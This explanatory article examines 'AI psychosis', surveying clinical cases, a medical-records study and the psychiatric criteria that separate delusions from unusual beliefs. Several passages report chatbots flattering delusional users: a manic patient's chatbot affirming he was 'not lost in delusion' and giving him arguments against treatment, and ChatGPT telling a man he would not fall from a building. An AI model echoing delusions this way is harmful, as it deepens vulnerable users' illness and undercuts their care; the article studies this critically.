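# Telling delusion from unusual belief when a chatbot cannot check what it is told

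## What is a delusion, and how did chatbots become involved?

A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence and that the person's culture does not explain. Clinicians dispute the exact criteria, but most would want to know more about someone who typed "The newscasters on TV can read my thoughts" into a chatbot. The chatbot cannot test this claim, though general knowledge makes it very improbable. It also has only the text to go on, and the writer may be frightened and short of sleep or may be drafting a short story. A psychiatrist who heard the same sentence could notice how fast the person was talking and ask the person's partner about the past week.

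An unusual belief is one that most people around the holder would reject. It is not necessarily false or a symptom. Conviction is how certain a person is, from slight suspicion to complete certainty. Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* lists its usual components as delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there) and disorganised thinking. PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* points out that psychosis is a symptom that can appear in many illnesses, not a diagnosis in itself. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, typically with little sleep, racing thoughts and an inflated sense of one's own importance. Severe mania can include delusions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when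 doing so is inaccurate or bad for the user.

Delusions about technology are much older than chatbots. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that patients quite often believe the radio or television is talking to them, yet nobody concludes that television makes people psychotic. He can truthfully and convincingly tell such a patient that television is a one-way medium, but he cannot offer the same reassurance about a chatbot, because it does answer.

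### The trouble with "AI psychosis"

The press calls these cases "AI psychosis". No diagnostic manual contains the term, and Torous regards it as a media label that people now attach to any case involving AI. The cases differ a good deal. PsyPost recounts one in which a man began a health experiment after consulting ChatGPT, poisoned himself with bromide, and developed paranoia and hallucinations. The bromide made him psychotic, and this did not require a chatbot to agree with any of his strange beliefs.

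Torous, with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient representative Spencer Roux, has proposed sorting cases by the role the AI plays. The AI can be a catalyst, which triggers symptoms in someone who had none, or an amplifier, which worsens existing symptoms. It can also be a co-author, which helps build a harmful story, or merely the object of the delusion.

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, prefers the term "AI-associated delusions", for reasons given in a March 2026 Știrile ProTV news report, *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*. The cases he had reviewed showed delusional thinking, but he had seen no evidence tying chatbots to the other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or disorganised thought. Many researchers also doubt that a chatbot could produce delusions in someone who was not already vulnerable, and "associated", unlike "induced",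 leaves that question open. The first reason may not hold for every patient, since Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, reported in 2025 that he had treated 12 heavy chatbot users whose symptoms included hallucinations and disorganised thinking. But the second reason is enough to justify the wording. An AI-associated delusion is therefore one that arises, grows or persists alongside chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for persistent false beliefs that the user and the AI build up together over a sustained interaction.

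### From a conjecture to clinical reports

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. As Augustin and colleagues summarise his argument, the exchanges feel realistic, and few users understand how chatbots work, which leaves room for paranoia. Østergaard called the idea "guesswork" in the title of a follow-up two years later. By then, users and their relatives were writing to him with their own stories.

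Those stories reached newspapers in the spring of 2025. DeepLearning.AI's *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* retells two of them. Anthony Tan, a 26-year-old software developer in Toronto, came to believe during conversations with ChatGPT that he was living in a simulation. He stopped eating and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward. A 42-year-old accountant in New York reached the same belief after weeks of conversation. He asked whether he would fly if he jumped off a 19-storey building believing with his whole soul that he could, and ChatGPT answered that he would not fall.

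Most of the early evidence came from press accounts. Morrin and a colleague had already met patients whose delusions a chatbot had confirmed, but when he began his review no clinical report of such a case existed, so he worked from 20 media stories. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) examined a similar set of about 15 cases in a conference abstract, *Delusions by design?*, and found three recurring themes: a spiritual or messianic revelation, a belief that the AI is sentient or godlike, and a romantic attachment to it. Use often began with practical tasks and then turned into fixation. They concluded that the evidence pointed to chatbots reinforcing delusions, not to new schizophrenia. Reporters choose striking cases, though, and Torous warns that their stories may leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia.

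Clinicians have since begun to fill that gap. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was in contact with a dead relative through a chatbot. She relapsed after returning to the chatbot, but she had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, so it is unclear which of the two contributed to the relapse.

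### A patient and his transcript

Unlike most of the newspaper stories, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes both a clinical examination and a transcript of the same episode. It describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history whose partner and friend brought him to an emergency department in England. About a week earlier, at a recreational event, he had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and a liquid preparation of the same drug, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours over six nights. He talked fast and jumped between ideas. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study it because of its link to AI. He had also been talking at length with ChatGPT, which was using the GPT-4o model, for what he called "post-psychedelic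 integration".

Doctors prescribed him olanzapine, an antipsychotic. He declined it and cited advice from the chatbot. They detained him under the Mental Health Act because he lacked the capacity to consent to admission.

The transcript begins after he took the drugs and ends with him in the emergency department awaiting detention. Some of the model's replies sensibly advised him not to leave his job without a plan, to sleep, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Most, however, encouraged his unusual beliefs. When he asked if he had "completed life", the reply was that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, the model at one point softened the idea to a dramatic shift in perception, but it also generated the reassurance that he was "not lost in delusion".

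Perhaps his most instructive question was about mania. The reply correctly noted that people in a manic state usually lose insight into their condition. It then treated his asking as a sign that he still had insight, so a question that could have raised doubt about his state became a reason to dismiss that doubt. He also asked whether the model's answers were correct, and the reply was that they were "correct for your situation".

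Shah and Morrin found no sign in the transcript that the man had asked for this kind of support, though he may have done so in another chat they did not have. He wrote afterwards that he had come to trust the chatbot because it had been reliable for years at home and at work, and that he had begun to ignore his family and doctors. He put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor.

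Shah and Morrin say that they cannot determine how much the chatbot contributed to the illness, and they consider the drugs the likelier cause. The drug use came first, and lack of sleep, gambling debts and a bereavement also weighed on him. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and he recovered over the following weeks. But he also stopped taking drugs, slept, had psychological treatment and took olanzapine for part of the time, so his recovery does little to show how much the chatbot contributed. There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that the chatbot's replies gave him arguments against treatment when he was deciding whether to accept it.

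### The proposed loop

The leading account of how such conversations could strengthen a delusion comes from Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*. The title borrows the psychiatric name for a rare condition in which one person passes a delusion on to another. In their version the influence runs both ways, and each round of the conversation feeds the next:

1. The user states an idea. It may be tentative, say that the newscasters seem to know what he is thinking.
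2. The model affirms the idea and adds to it. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings that people give to sample replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them, so the training rewards agreement.
3. The user's conviction rises. People already read evidence in favour of what they believe (confirmation bias), and here the apparent evidence arrives in fluent, confident prose from something that feels like a person.
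4. The next message starts from the stronger version: the newscasters do know, and he wants to find out why they chose him. The model generates its next reply from the whole conversation so far, which now contains both the bolder claim and its own earlier agreement.

Dohnány and colleagues call the result an "echo chamber of one". A friend who heard about the newscasters might look worried or change the subject, and the user would have to deal with that reaction. In the loop with the chatbot, he mostly gets back an expanded version of his own idea. Augustin and colleagues add that friends also get tired and go home, while a chatbot can continue indefinitely.

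In step 2, what the chatbot adds matters as much as its agreement. Augustin and colleagues cite press reports of a man who asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. The output listed supposed references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. Augustin and colleagues propose that such personalised material combines with sycophancy and the model's tendency to mirror a user's language to produce an "amplification spiral". They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

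Step 2 has better support than step 3. Shah and Morrin's transcript shows step 2 happening, and studies of larger collections of chat logs have found that chatbots often agree with delusional users. For step 3, a transcript is weaker evidence, because a person in early mania would probably type bolder and bolder claims whatever the chatbot replied. Shah and Morrin cite research by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. That is the kind of effect step 3 requires, but an extreme attitude falls short of a delusion. Dohnány and colleagues support the loop with simulated conversations, which can show that it is possible but not how often it happens to real patients.

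Causation remains unproven. ScienceAlert's *Cases of 'AI Psychosis' Are Being Reported. How Dangerous Is It?* reports that there is no evidence that AI causes psychosis outright. Illness could instead lead to chatbot use, since people who are becoming manic stay up all night and want someone to talk to. Some cases will also be coincidence. ChatGPT reportedly had 800 million weekly users by 2025, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues in an overview for a psychiatry podcast, and among that many people, many will have a first psychotic episode for unrelated reasons while using a chatbot.

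### Counting cases at one medical centre

Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee found that 61% of the centre's "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. They published the finding in *Characterizing artificial intelligence psychosis in a large medical setting* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 7 October 2026). Clinicians at the centre had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI and checked the records to see how common this was, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Torous, by contrast, had expected a wave of such patients in his Boston clinic, but it had not come.

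The records covered 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The team searched the records for AI-related words, kept the patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and then read the notes by hand. That left 73 patients, whom the team divided into three groups. This description of the search comes from Lee (2026), *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean blog post that relies here on Dolan (2026), *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*. The first-episode counts given below for the second and third groups are calculated from the percentages in Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026).

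| Group | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use judged to have worsened psychosis ("AI psychosis") | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, no evidence of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 patients in the first group amount to 0.013% of everyone in the records, or about one in 7,700. That is probably an undercount because, as Lee notes, chatbot use appears in the notes only if somebody asks about it. Among the 45 patients whose notes record actual chatbot use, the team judged that it had made 28, or 62%, worse. That proportion is surely too high, since few clinicians record harmless uses such as looking up a recipe. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania measures something different, because it comes from an automated analysis of conversations and not from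 examinations of patients.

Using the four roles that Torous and his co-authors proposed, the team classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. Seventeen patients (61%) were in a first episode, but the team classed the chatbot as a catalyst for only three patients overall, so for at least 14 of the 17, the team did not think it had started the symptoms.

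Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers link this to that model's known sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for the link because more than half of the study period fell after that date, chatbot use was growing throughout, and the notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. Psychiatric News also notes that the study covered a single site and that nobody has clinically validated its rating system.

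Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because their experiences are new and confusing and they are "hungry for answers". That is plausible, and it fits the man who asked ChatGPT what mania was. But clinicians may also take a fuller history from new patients, and so hear about chatbots more often from first-episode patients than from those they have treated for years. Routinely asking every patient about chatbot use, at every stage of illness, would show how much of the difference is due to clinicians questioning new patients more thoroughly.

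## How do clinicians tell a delusion from an unusual belief?

The Vanderbilt team started with patients whom clinicians had already diagnosed with psychosis, a diagnosis that often rests on judging some belief to be a delusion. Two manuals guide that judgement: the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5), and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11). Both define a delusion, but critics have found counterexamples to each of the main criteria. Clinicians still agree fairly well on which patients have delusions, which suggests that they rely on more than the definitions.

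### What the manuals require

DSM-5 contains two definitions of delusion, which *Delusions in DSM 5* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2013) sets side by side. The glossary keeps the older DSM-IV definition, in which a delusion is a false belief that comes from a faulty inference about the outside world and that the person keeps despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof that it is wrong. It exempts beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. The chapter on psychotic disorders drops the word "false" and instead defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". According to the chapter, a delusion is sometimes hard to distinguish from a strongly held idea, and the difference lies partly in how firmly the person keeps the belief despite clear evidence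 against it.

CISMeF's *ICD-11 code : MB26.0*, an entry in a French database of medical terms, reproduces the ICD-11 definition, which is looser in two ways. The belief may be "demonstrably untrue or not shared by others", so a true belief can qualify if nobody else holds it. Contrary evidence may also change the person's mind, but only briefly. ICD-11 keeps the exemption for beliefs that the person's culture or subculture accepts.

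### A delusion can be true

Suppose a man is certain that his wife is having an affair because she has moved the kettle and a blue car stood outside on Tuesday. He checks her clothes every night and follows her to work. A psychiatrist would probably diagnose a delusion of jealousy. Now suppose that his wife really is having an affair, which has nothing to do with the kettle or the car. His belief is true, but he reasons and behaves exactly as before, and he needs help just as much. If a delusion had to be false, the psychiatrist would have to withdraw the diagnosis on learning of the affair, which seems absurd. The man's error is inferring an affair from the kettle and the car, and the glossary's phrase about faulty inference describes that error better than the word "false" does.

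Clinicians rarely test whether the claim is true. Mind Hacks' *Mind control and the modern citizen* (2007) describes a proposal from campaigners who believe that the government is testing mind-control technology on people. They want psychiatrists to put anyone who reports a microwave attack into a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves, and see whether the experiences stop. The result would be hard to interpret, since a person who still felt the attack inside the cage could conclude that the weapon gets through metal. But the campaigners have a point, because psychiatrists mostly assume that such claims are false, and some writers in the medical literature have argued for dropping falsity as a criterion of delusion for this reason. The assumption is usually safe for microwave weapons but less so for claims about a neighbour or an employer, and clinicians do sometimes mistake a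 true claim for a delusion.

Clinicians cannot test some claims. Hopkins Guides' *Delusions*, a reference page for clinicians, defines a delusion as "fixed, false, and idiosyncratic", but advises careful thought before applying the label to beliefs whose truth nobody can establish, including cultural and religious ones. If a patient reports that God spoke to him last night, neither a psychiatrist nor a chatbot can check whether it happened.

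### Ordinary beliefs can be fixed

Most people have some belief that no argument will change. A father may still believe his son is innocent after the son has confessed, and committed party members seldom change sides because of an economic statistic. According to *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Western Buddhist meditators, the DSM's definition of delusion is broad enough to include religious beliefs and conspiracy theories that many people would not consider delusional.

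Delusions may also be less fixed than the definitions imply. Studies by Brett-Jones, Garety and Hemsley (1987) and by Colbert, Peters and Garety (2010) suggest that patients may be no more certain of their delusions than other people are of their religious or idiosyncratic beliefs. ICD-11 allows for brief wavering but sets no limit on how long it can last.

Unfalsifiable claims, those that no observation could show to be false, cause a different difficulty. A person can resist conflicting evidence only if there is some. Nothing could count against the claim "God has chosen me for a task that He will reveal in time", so a clinician cannot observe whether evidence would change the person's mind. The clinician can ask what would make him doubt the claim. His answer may be revealing, but it describes his attitude to the belief, not his response to actual evidence.

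### Who counts as the person's culture?

The cultural exemption keeps psychiatrists from diagnosing everyone in a congregation as delusional, but it is hard to apply when someone changes groups. A woman from a secular family who joins a church where people expect to hear God's voice has a belief that her parents reject and her new friends share. The ICD-11 entry for religious delusion, reproduced in Find-A-Code's *MB26.08 Religious delusion* (2024), uses the person's own religious group as the standard, so her belief would not count as a delusion. The founder of a new religion has no such group at first, and on a literal reading of the exemption would be delusional until enough people shared the belief. *Religious delusion or religious belief?* (2024) argues that every principle proposed for separating the two has failed.

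The internet makes it much easier to find people who agree. Bell, Maiden and colleagues (2006), in *‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet*, collected ten personal websites by people who reported that someone was controlling their minds. One blamed the Dutch government and its network of transmitters, another the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and another an implanted chip. The team added thirty personal accounts of cancer, depression or being stalked, and gave plain printouts of all forty to three psychiatrists who did not know the purpose of the study. All three judged all ten mind-control accounts delusional. Seven of the ten people who wrote those accounts also mentioned contact with psychiatric services.

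The team then traced the links from the ten sites. Sites in the resulting network were on average 1.6 links apart, against 4.5 in a random network of the same size and between 1.3 and 2.4 in three known social networks. Two sites linked to the same third site were much less likely to be linked to each other than in the social networks, but the mind-control network still looked far more like a community than like a random collection of pages. If it is a subculture, its members' beliefs are exempt from the definition of delusion. Bell and colleagues remark that a person could then "cure" a delusion by going online and joining people who believe the same thing.

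This paradox is only partial. The authors seem to have agreed that mind-control technology exists and is used on ordinary people, but they disagreed about who was responsible, and none of them could confirm that the Mounties had singled out one particular man. A clinician can therefore accept that a subculture believes the general claim and still ask whether anyone else shares the person's belief about himself. This distinction covers many cases because delusions of persecution and grandeur are mostly about the person himself. It does not help when a group also accepts the personal claim, as followers accept a prophet's claims about himself.

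A believer can get a chatbot to agree with him without finding another person who does. It would be odd to say this makes his belief "shared by others" under ICD-11, because a sycophantic model would also agree with many other users whose claims contradict his.

Sometimes people in the same culture disagree about how to view a belief. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, consider the reactions when a public figure declares that his AI is conscious. Some people suspect AI psychosis, some think he should read more philosophy, and others are pleased that the mainstream has finally understood. A clinician who wanted to apply the cultural exemption to this claim would first have to decide which group's view counts as the cultural norm.

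### Grading how the person holds the belief

Because of these difficulties, many researchers grade a belief on several scales as well as asking whether it is a delusion. As the psychologist Emmanuelle Peters put it, in a line quoted in *The neurobiology of schizotypy*, "It is not what you believe but how you believe it." Her questionnaire, the Peters et al. Delusions Inventory, has 21 questions in its current short form. One is whether things in magazines or on television ever seem written especially for the respondent. Anyone who answers yes then rates three things from 1 to 5: distress, preoccupation (how much they think about it) and conviction. According to *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style*, a 5 for preoccupation means thinking about it all the time, and a 5 for conviction means believing it is absolutely true.

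The Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales (PSYRATS) also measure how a delusion affects the person's life. In *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, participants put their delusion into one sentence, for instance that a neighbour is watching them through cameras in the home. They then answered six questions about it, each scored from 0 to 4. Two questions were about preoccupation, two about distress, one about conviction and one about disruption to daily life.

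Suppose two people are equally sure that television newscasters can read their thoughts. One thinks about it during the evening news, finds it rather funny, and goes to work the next morning. The other thinks about it all day, has unplugged the television, and is too frightened to leave the house. A yes-or-no definition would classify them the same way, but their PSYRATS scores would be very different.

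Peters, Day and colleagues (1999), in *Delusional ideation in religious and psychotic populations*, made this kind of comparison with real groups. They gave an earlier version of the inventory to members of two new religious movements, Druids and Hare Krishnas, and to psychotic inpatients with delusions. Christians and people with no religion served as controls. The Druids and Hare Krishnas reported more delusion-like beliefs than either control group. The researchers found no difference between them and the inpatients in the number of such beliefs or in conviction, but the inpatients were more distressed by their beliefs and more preoccupied with them.

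That result supports grading, though the choice of groups probably exaggerates it. People usually enter a psychiatric ward because they are distressed or can no longer cope, so a sample of inpatients will almost inevitably score high on distress. Being in hospital is also distressing. And finding no difference in conviction between two groups does not show that their conviction is equal, since a larger sample might have revealed a gap.

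### Is complete certainty the dividing line?

Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who studies the early stages of psychosis, says in the National Academy of Medicine interview *What is AI Psychosis?* that 100% conviction defines a delusion. He calls a belief held with 1% to 99% conviction an unusual idea or an "attenuated" delusion, because the person still has some doubt. He describes a clinical scale from 0 to 6, on which 1 or 2 is typical, 3 to 5 is a problem but still short of a delusion, and only 6 is fully delusional. He thinks that most people, perhaps all, have some ideas that would register on such a scale. He also expects that people with fringe beliefs would turn out to be less than certain if someone pressed them to commit themselves.

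Girgis considers the last percentage point of conviction very important because he regards psychosis at full conviction as irreversible, meaning that medication can often control it but the person remains vulnerable to relapse. In his view, a chatbot does reversible harm by raising someone's conviction from 20% to 30%, but irreversible harm by raising it from 99% to 100%.

If Druids and Hare Krishnas can be as certain as psychotic inpatients and remain well, complete certainty is not enough to make a belief a delusion. Girgis could reply that Peters and colleagues used a questionnaire, where people can easily circle a 5 for certainty. The same people might have admitted some doubt to an interviewer who pressed them. To settle this, clinicians could interview both groups without knowing who belonged to which, and press everyone equally hard about how sure they were.

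His claim that a delusion requires complete certainty looks weaker. It conflicts with the studies suggesting that patients are often no more certain than ordinary believers. It also equates certainty with being closed to challenge, but there is some evidence that equally certain people can differ in how open they are. *Psychological characteristics of religious delusions* compared religious with other delusions among 383 people with delusions and a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis. Those with religious delusions were just as convinced as the rest, but more willing to consider alternatives.

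A follow-up study could test whether Girgis's line at 100% conviction is a real boundary. Researchers would rate a large group of people with unusual beliefs on conviction, distress, preoccupation and disruption, then check two years later who had needed hospital treatment or lost a job. The boundary would be real if outcomes were sharply worse only for people who had been completely certain. If outcomes worsened gradually with conviction, or tracked distress and preoccupation instead, 100% would be only a convenient cutoff.

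For now, conviction seems most useful for judging how far a delusion has developed in someone who is already unwell, and distress for judging whether a person with a strange belief needs help. Neither is enough on its own. A man in a manic state who believes his brain has been perfected may feel wonderful, so a clinician who looked only for distress would miss that he needs help.

### Overvalued ideas

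A belief can take over someone's life without being a delusion. Psychiatrists call such a belief an overvalued idea. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) traces the concept to the psychiatrist Carl Wernicke in the late nineteenth century. An overvalued idea fits the person's values and personality, grows stronger over time, and can lead them to sacrifice money and friendships for it. Most research on overvalued ideas concerns eating disorders such as anorexia.

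Kristinsdottir and colleagues list several ways to tell an overvalued idea from a delusion. An overvalued idea builds up gradually, while a delusion usually begins suddenly. Someone with an overvalued idea cares a great deal what others think of it, is pleased or upset by their reactions, and can usually explain fairly coherently why they believe it. Someone with a delusion tends not to care what others think of it. An obsession differs from both because the person does not want the thought and is often ashamed of it.

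People are thought to hold overvalued ideas less firmly than delusions, yet an overvalued idea can preoccupy a person more. This counts against using preoccupation as a sign of delusion, since a campaigner who thinks only about his cause could score higher on preoccupation than many psychotic patients. Preoccupation may still show that a belief is doing harm.

The manuals also differ on overvalued ideas. In DSM-5, an overvalued idea must be one that the person's culture does not accept. In ICD-11, it can be conventional, such as a religious or political opinion, if it is intense enough to disrupt the person's life.

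The forensic psychiatrist Tahir Rahman and his colleagues have built on the older European concept to describe violent extremists. Their "extreme overvalued belief" is one that a person shares with a group, holds rigidly and in black-and-white terms, and defends with strong emotion. It often feeds on a personal grievance and becomes more dominant over time. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* applies this kind of reasoning to Heaven's Gate, a Californian group whose 39 members killed themselves because they expected their souls to board a spaceship behind a comet, and classes their beliefs as rigid but not delusional. Heaven's Gate is also a counterexample to judging a belief by its effect on a person's life, since beliefs classed as non-delusional led the members to kill themselves.

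The distinction matters in court because a delusion can excuse a defendant, while an extreme overvalued belief cannot. There is preliminary evidence that forensic psychiatrists can tell delusions, obsessions and overvalued beliefs apart if they receive clear definitions. But Kristinsdottir and colleagues also report objections that the category of extreme overvalued belief is too broad, that its proponents have not justified the word "extreme", and that psychiatrists can apply it only after a crime. The last objection is serious for anyone who hopes to use the concept to prevent violence, because many people hold rigid, emotional beliefs that they share with a group, and very few of them become violent.

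### Two reports on Anders Breivik

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and shot dead 69 more at a Norwegian Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. Two pairs of psychiatrists examined him and reached opposite conclusions. According to *Delusions and Responsibility for Action*, delusions alone would have indicated that he was not responsible under Norwegian law, so the judgment of his responsibility depended heavily on whether the psychiatrists classed his beliefs as delusions.

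The first pair spent 36 hours examining Breivik, partly through interviews, and also spoke to his mother. According to *Promoting a Safe Environment in Our Cities*, they concluded that he had been psychotic both when he planned the attacks and when he carried them out. They were struck by his claims that he was the ideological leader of an organisation called the Knights Templar and had attended its founding ceremony in London in 2002, and by his belief that he would soon be the new regent of Norway. In 2012 another pair found no psychosis and diagnosed a severe narcissistic personality disorder and a tendency to pathological lying.

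The falsity of Breivik's beliefs does not explain the disagreement. *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* recounts that the Knights Templar turned out to consist only of Breivik himself. The test of cultural acceptance gives different results for different beliefs he held. He had copied large parts of his 1,500-page manifesto from other right-wing writers. According to *Frendak to Phenis to Breivik*, he told the court that he had acted in defence of his nation, in line with the views of far-right militants. A subculture shared those views, and Rahman's concept fits them well. But no movement shared his belief that he was about to become regent, so a psychiatrist who concentrates on the politics will see an extremist, while one who concentrates on the regency is more likely to see a psychotic patient.

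The diagnosis of pathological lying also raises the question of whether Breivik believed what he said, which neither manual's definition answers. If he invented the Knights Templar to make himself important, he did not believe in it, so it was not a delusion. *Promoting a Safe Environment in Our Cities* says his history makes it clear that he was not psychotic, which is too confident given that psychiatrists who had examined him concluded the opposite. The court found him legally responsible in August 2012, but the clinical question remained open to argument.

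### How often do clinicians agree?

Breivik's case is famous partly because the disagreement was so complete. In ordinary research settings clinicians do better. Researchers usually measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2006), in *Diagnosing delusions*, reviewed the published studies and calculated a mean kappa of 0.69 for delusions in general, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two psychiatrists each found delusions in half of 100 patients, they would agree on about 50 by chance. With a kappa of 0.69, they would agree on about 85.

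Agreement in everyday practice is probably lower than this average, because some of the best results came from specially trained raters who watched videotaped interviews. Agreement also depended a good deal on the definition used, ranging from 0.28 to 0.81 across diagnostic systems in a 1982 study by Endicott and colleagues.

Agreement was much lower when psychiatrists judged whether a delusion was "bizarre", which in DSM-5 means clearly implausible, impossible for people from the same culture to understand, and not derived from ordinary life. The mean kappa was 0.52. It fell to 0.39, or agreement on about 70 patients in 100 on the same assumptions, when Bell and colleagues left out studies with serious flaws, such as raters who had discussed cases beforehand. In one of the sounder studies, *Interrater reliability of ratings of delusions and bizarre delusions*, Mojtabai and Nicholson (1995)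 gave 30 written cases to 50 randomly chosen psychiatrists and obtained kappas between 0.38 and 0.43. Psychiatrists therefore agree less on how impossible a claim is than on whether a patient has a delusion at all. This is a problem for chatbots, which often have little except the claim to go on.

The three psychiatrists who read the mind-control websites agreed perfectly about those ten texts, but the task was easy because the texts described brain implants and telepathic amplifiers, while the comparison texts described cancer, depression and being stalked. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because psychiatrists who all assume that microwave weapons don't exist would agree about anyone who reports being hit by one, even if that assumption were wrong.

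Raters can apply the graded scales very consistently. The *French version validation of the psychotic symptom rating scales (PSYRATS)* included 94 people with delusions. Agreement between raters on the delusion items ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 on a related statistic and was lowest for disruption to life. But because these participants already had delusions, the raters were measuring severity and did not have to decide whether a belief was a delusion.

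Clinicians find it harder to diagnose the illness than to recognize the symptom. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Any two doctors agreed in about 55% of cases, and their diagnoses were least accurate for schizophrenia and related disorders.

### What each criterion requires

Only the falsity criterion depends directly on whether the claim is true. Fixity depends on it in part, because a person can resist evidence against a claim only if such evidence exists. All the other criteria require knowledge of the person, including sincerity, which was in question with Breivik.

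| Criterion | Must the clinician know whether the claim is true? | What the clinician must know about the person | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Yes | Nothing | The jealous husband whose wife is unfaithful |
| Faulty inference | No | How he came to believe it | Gamblers' superstitions and other everyday bad reasoning |
| Fixity | In part | How he responds to contrary evidence | Firm political beliefs; claims that nothing could disprove |
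| Cultural acceptance | No | Which groups he belongs to and what they believe | Founders of religions; online groups |
| Conviction | No | How sure he is when someone presses him | Druids and Hare Krishnas as certain as inpatients |
| Distress | No | How the belief makes him feel | Elated people in a manic state |
| Preoccupation | No | How much of the day he spends on it | Overvalued ideas |
| Effect on life | No | What has changed in his sleep, work and relationships | Heaven's Gate |
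| Sincerity | No | Whether he means what he says | Most ordinary beliefs are sincere too |

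## How much can a chatbot tell from text alone?

Suppose someone types "My employer has put a tracker in my car" into a chatbot. The chatbot cannot tell from this message whether the tracker exists or whether the writer is ill, and answering one question would not settle the other. Some employers do track cars, so a healthy employee may have found a real device. Another may have mistaken an ordinary car part for a tracker. Someone in a first episode of psychosis may be certain of a tracker that does not exist, or may happen to be right, like the husband with delusional jealousy whose wife really was unfaithful.

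Suppose a user writes that their employer has put a tracker under their car. A mechanic could check whether the tracker is there, but that wouldn't establish whether the user is delusional, which depends on things like conviction, distress and sleep. The claim itself is still some evidence. Hardly anyone who is well sincerely reports that newscasters read their thoughts, so that claim is strong evidence of illness. The tracker claim is weak evidence because plenty of healthy people are suspicious of their employers.

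### What the clinician has and what the chatbot has

| Information | Clinician in an interview | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep and speech | Hears how fast the person talks and asks about sleep | What the user types, and perhaps the times of the messages |
| Daily functioning | Asks about work, money and meals; may notice self-neglect | What the user mentions |
| Relatives' accounts | Can phone a partner or parent | Usually none |
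| Culture | Can ask the person and the family what their community believes | The user's description, plus general knowledge of religions and movements |
| Change over time | Earlier notes and relatives' memories | Earlier conversations, if the product keeps them |
| Life between appointments | Little | Possibly hours of messages every day |
| Public facts | Seldom checks | Web search, if the product includes it |

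A chatbot probably loses the most by being unable to talk to the user's relatives. It can ask about sleep, but only the user answers, and people in a manic state often do not see that anything is wrong. A partner and a friend took Shah and Morrin's patient to hospital.

Clinicians see their patients only now and then. Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, point out that occasional interviews can miss changes in delusional thinking and depend on the patient's memory. A chat log records what the person wrote at the time, and it can be very long. The 19 users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had exchanged about 391,000 messages with chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 each. In these logs the researchers found pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light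 travel (nine users), rituals (six), a feeling of having supernatural powers (four) and a feeling of being watched (three). However, all 19 users had come to harm, so the logs cannot show how often the same signs appear in people who do not.

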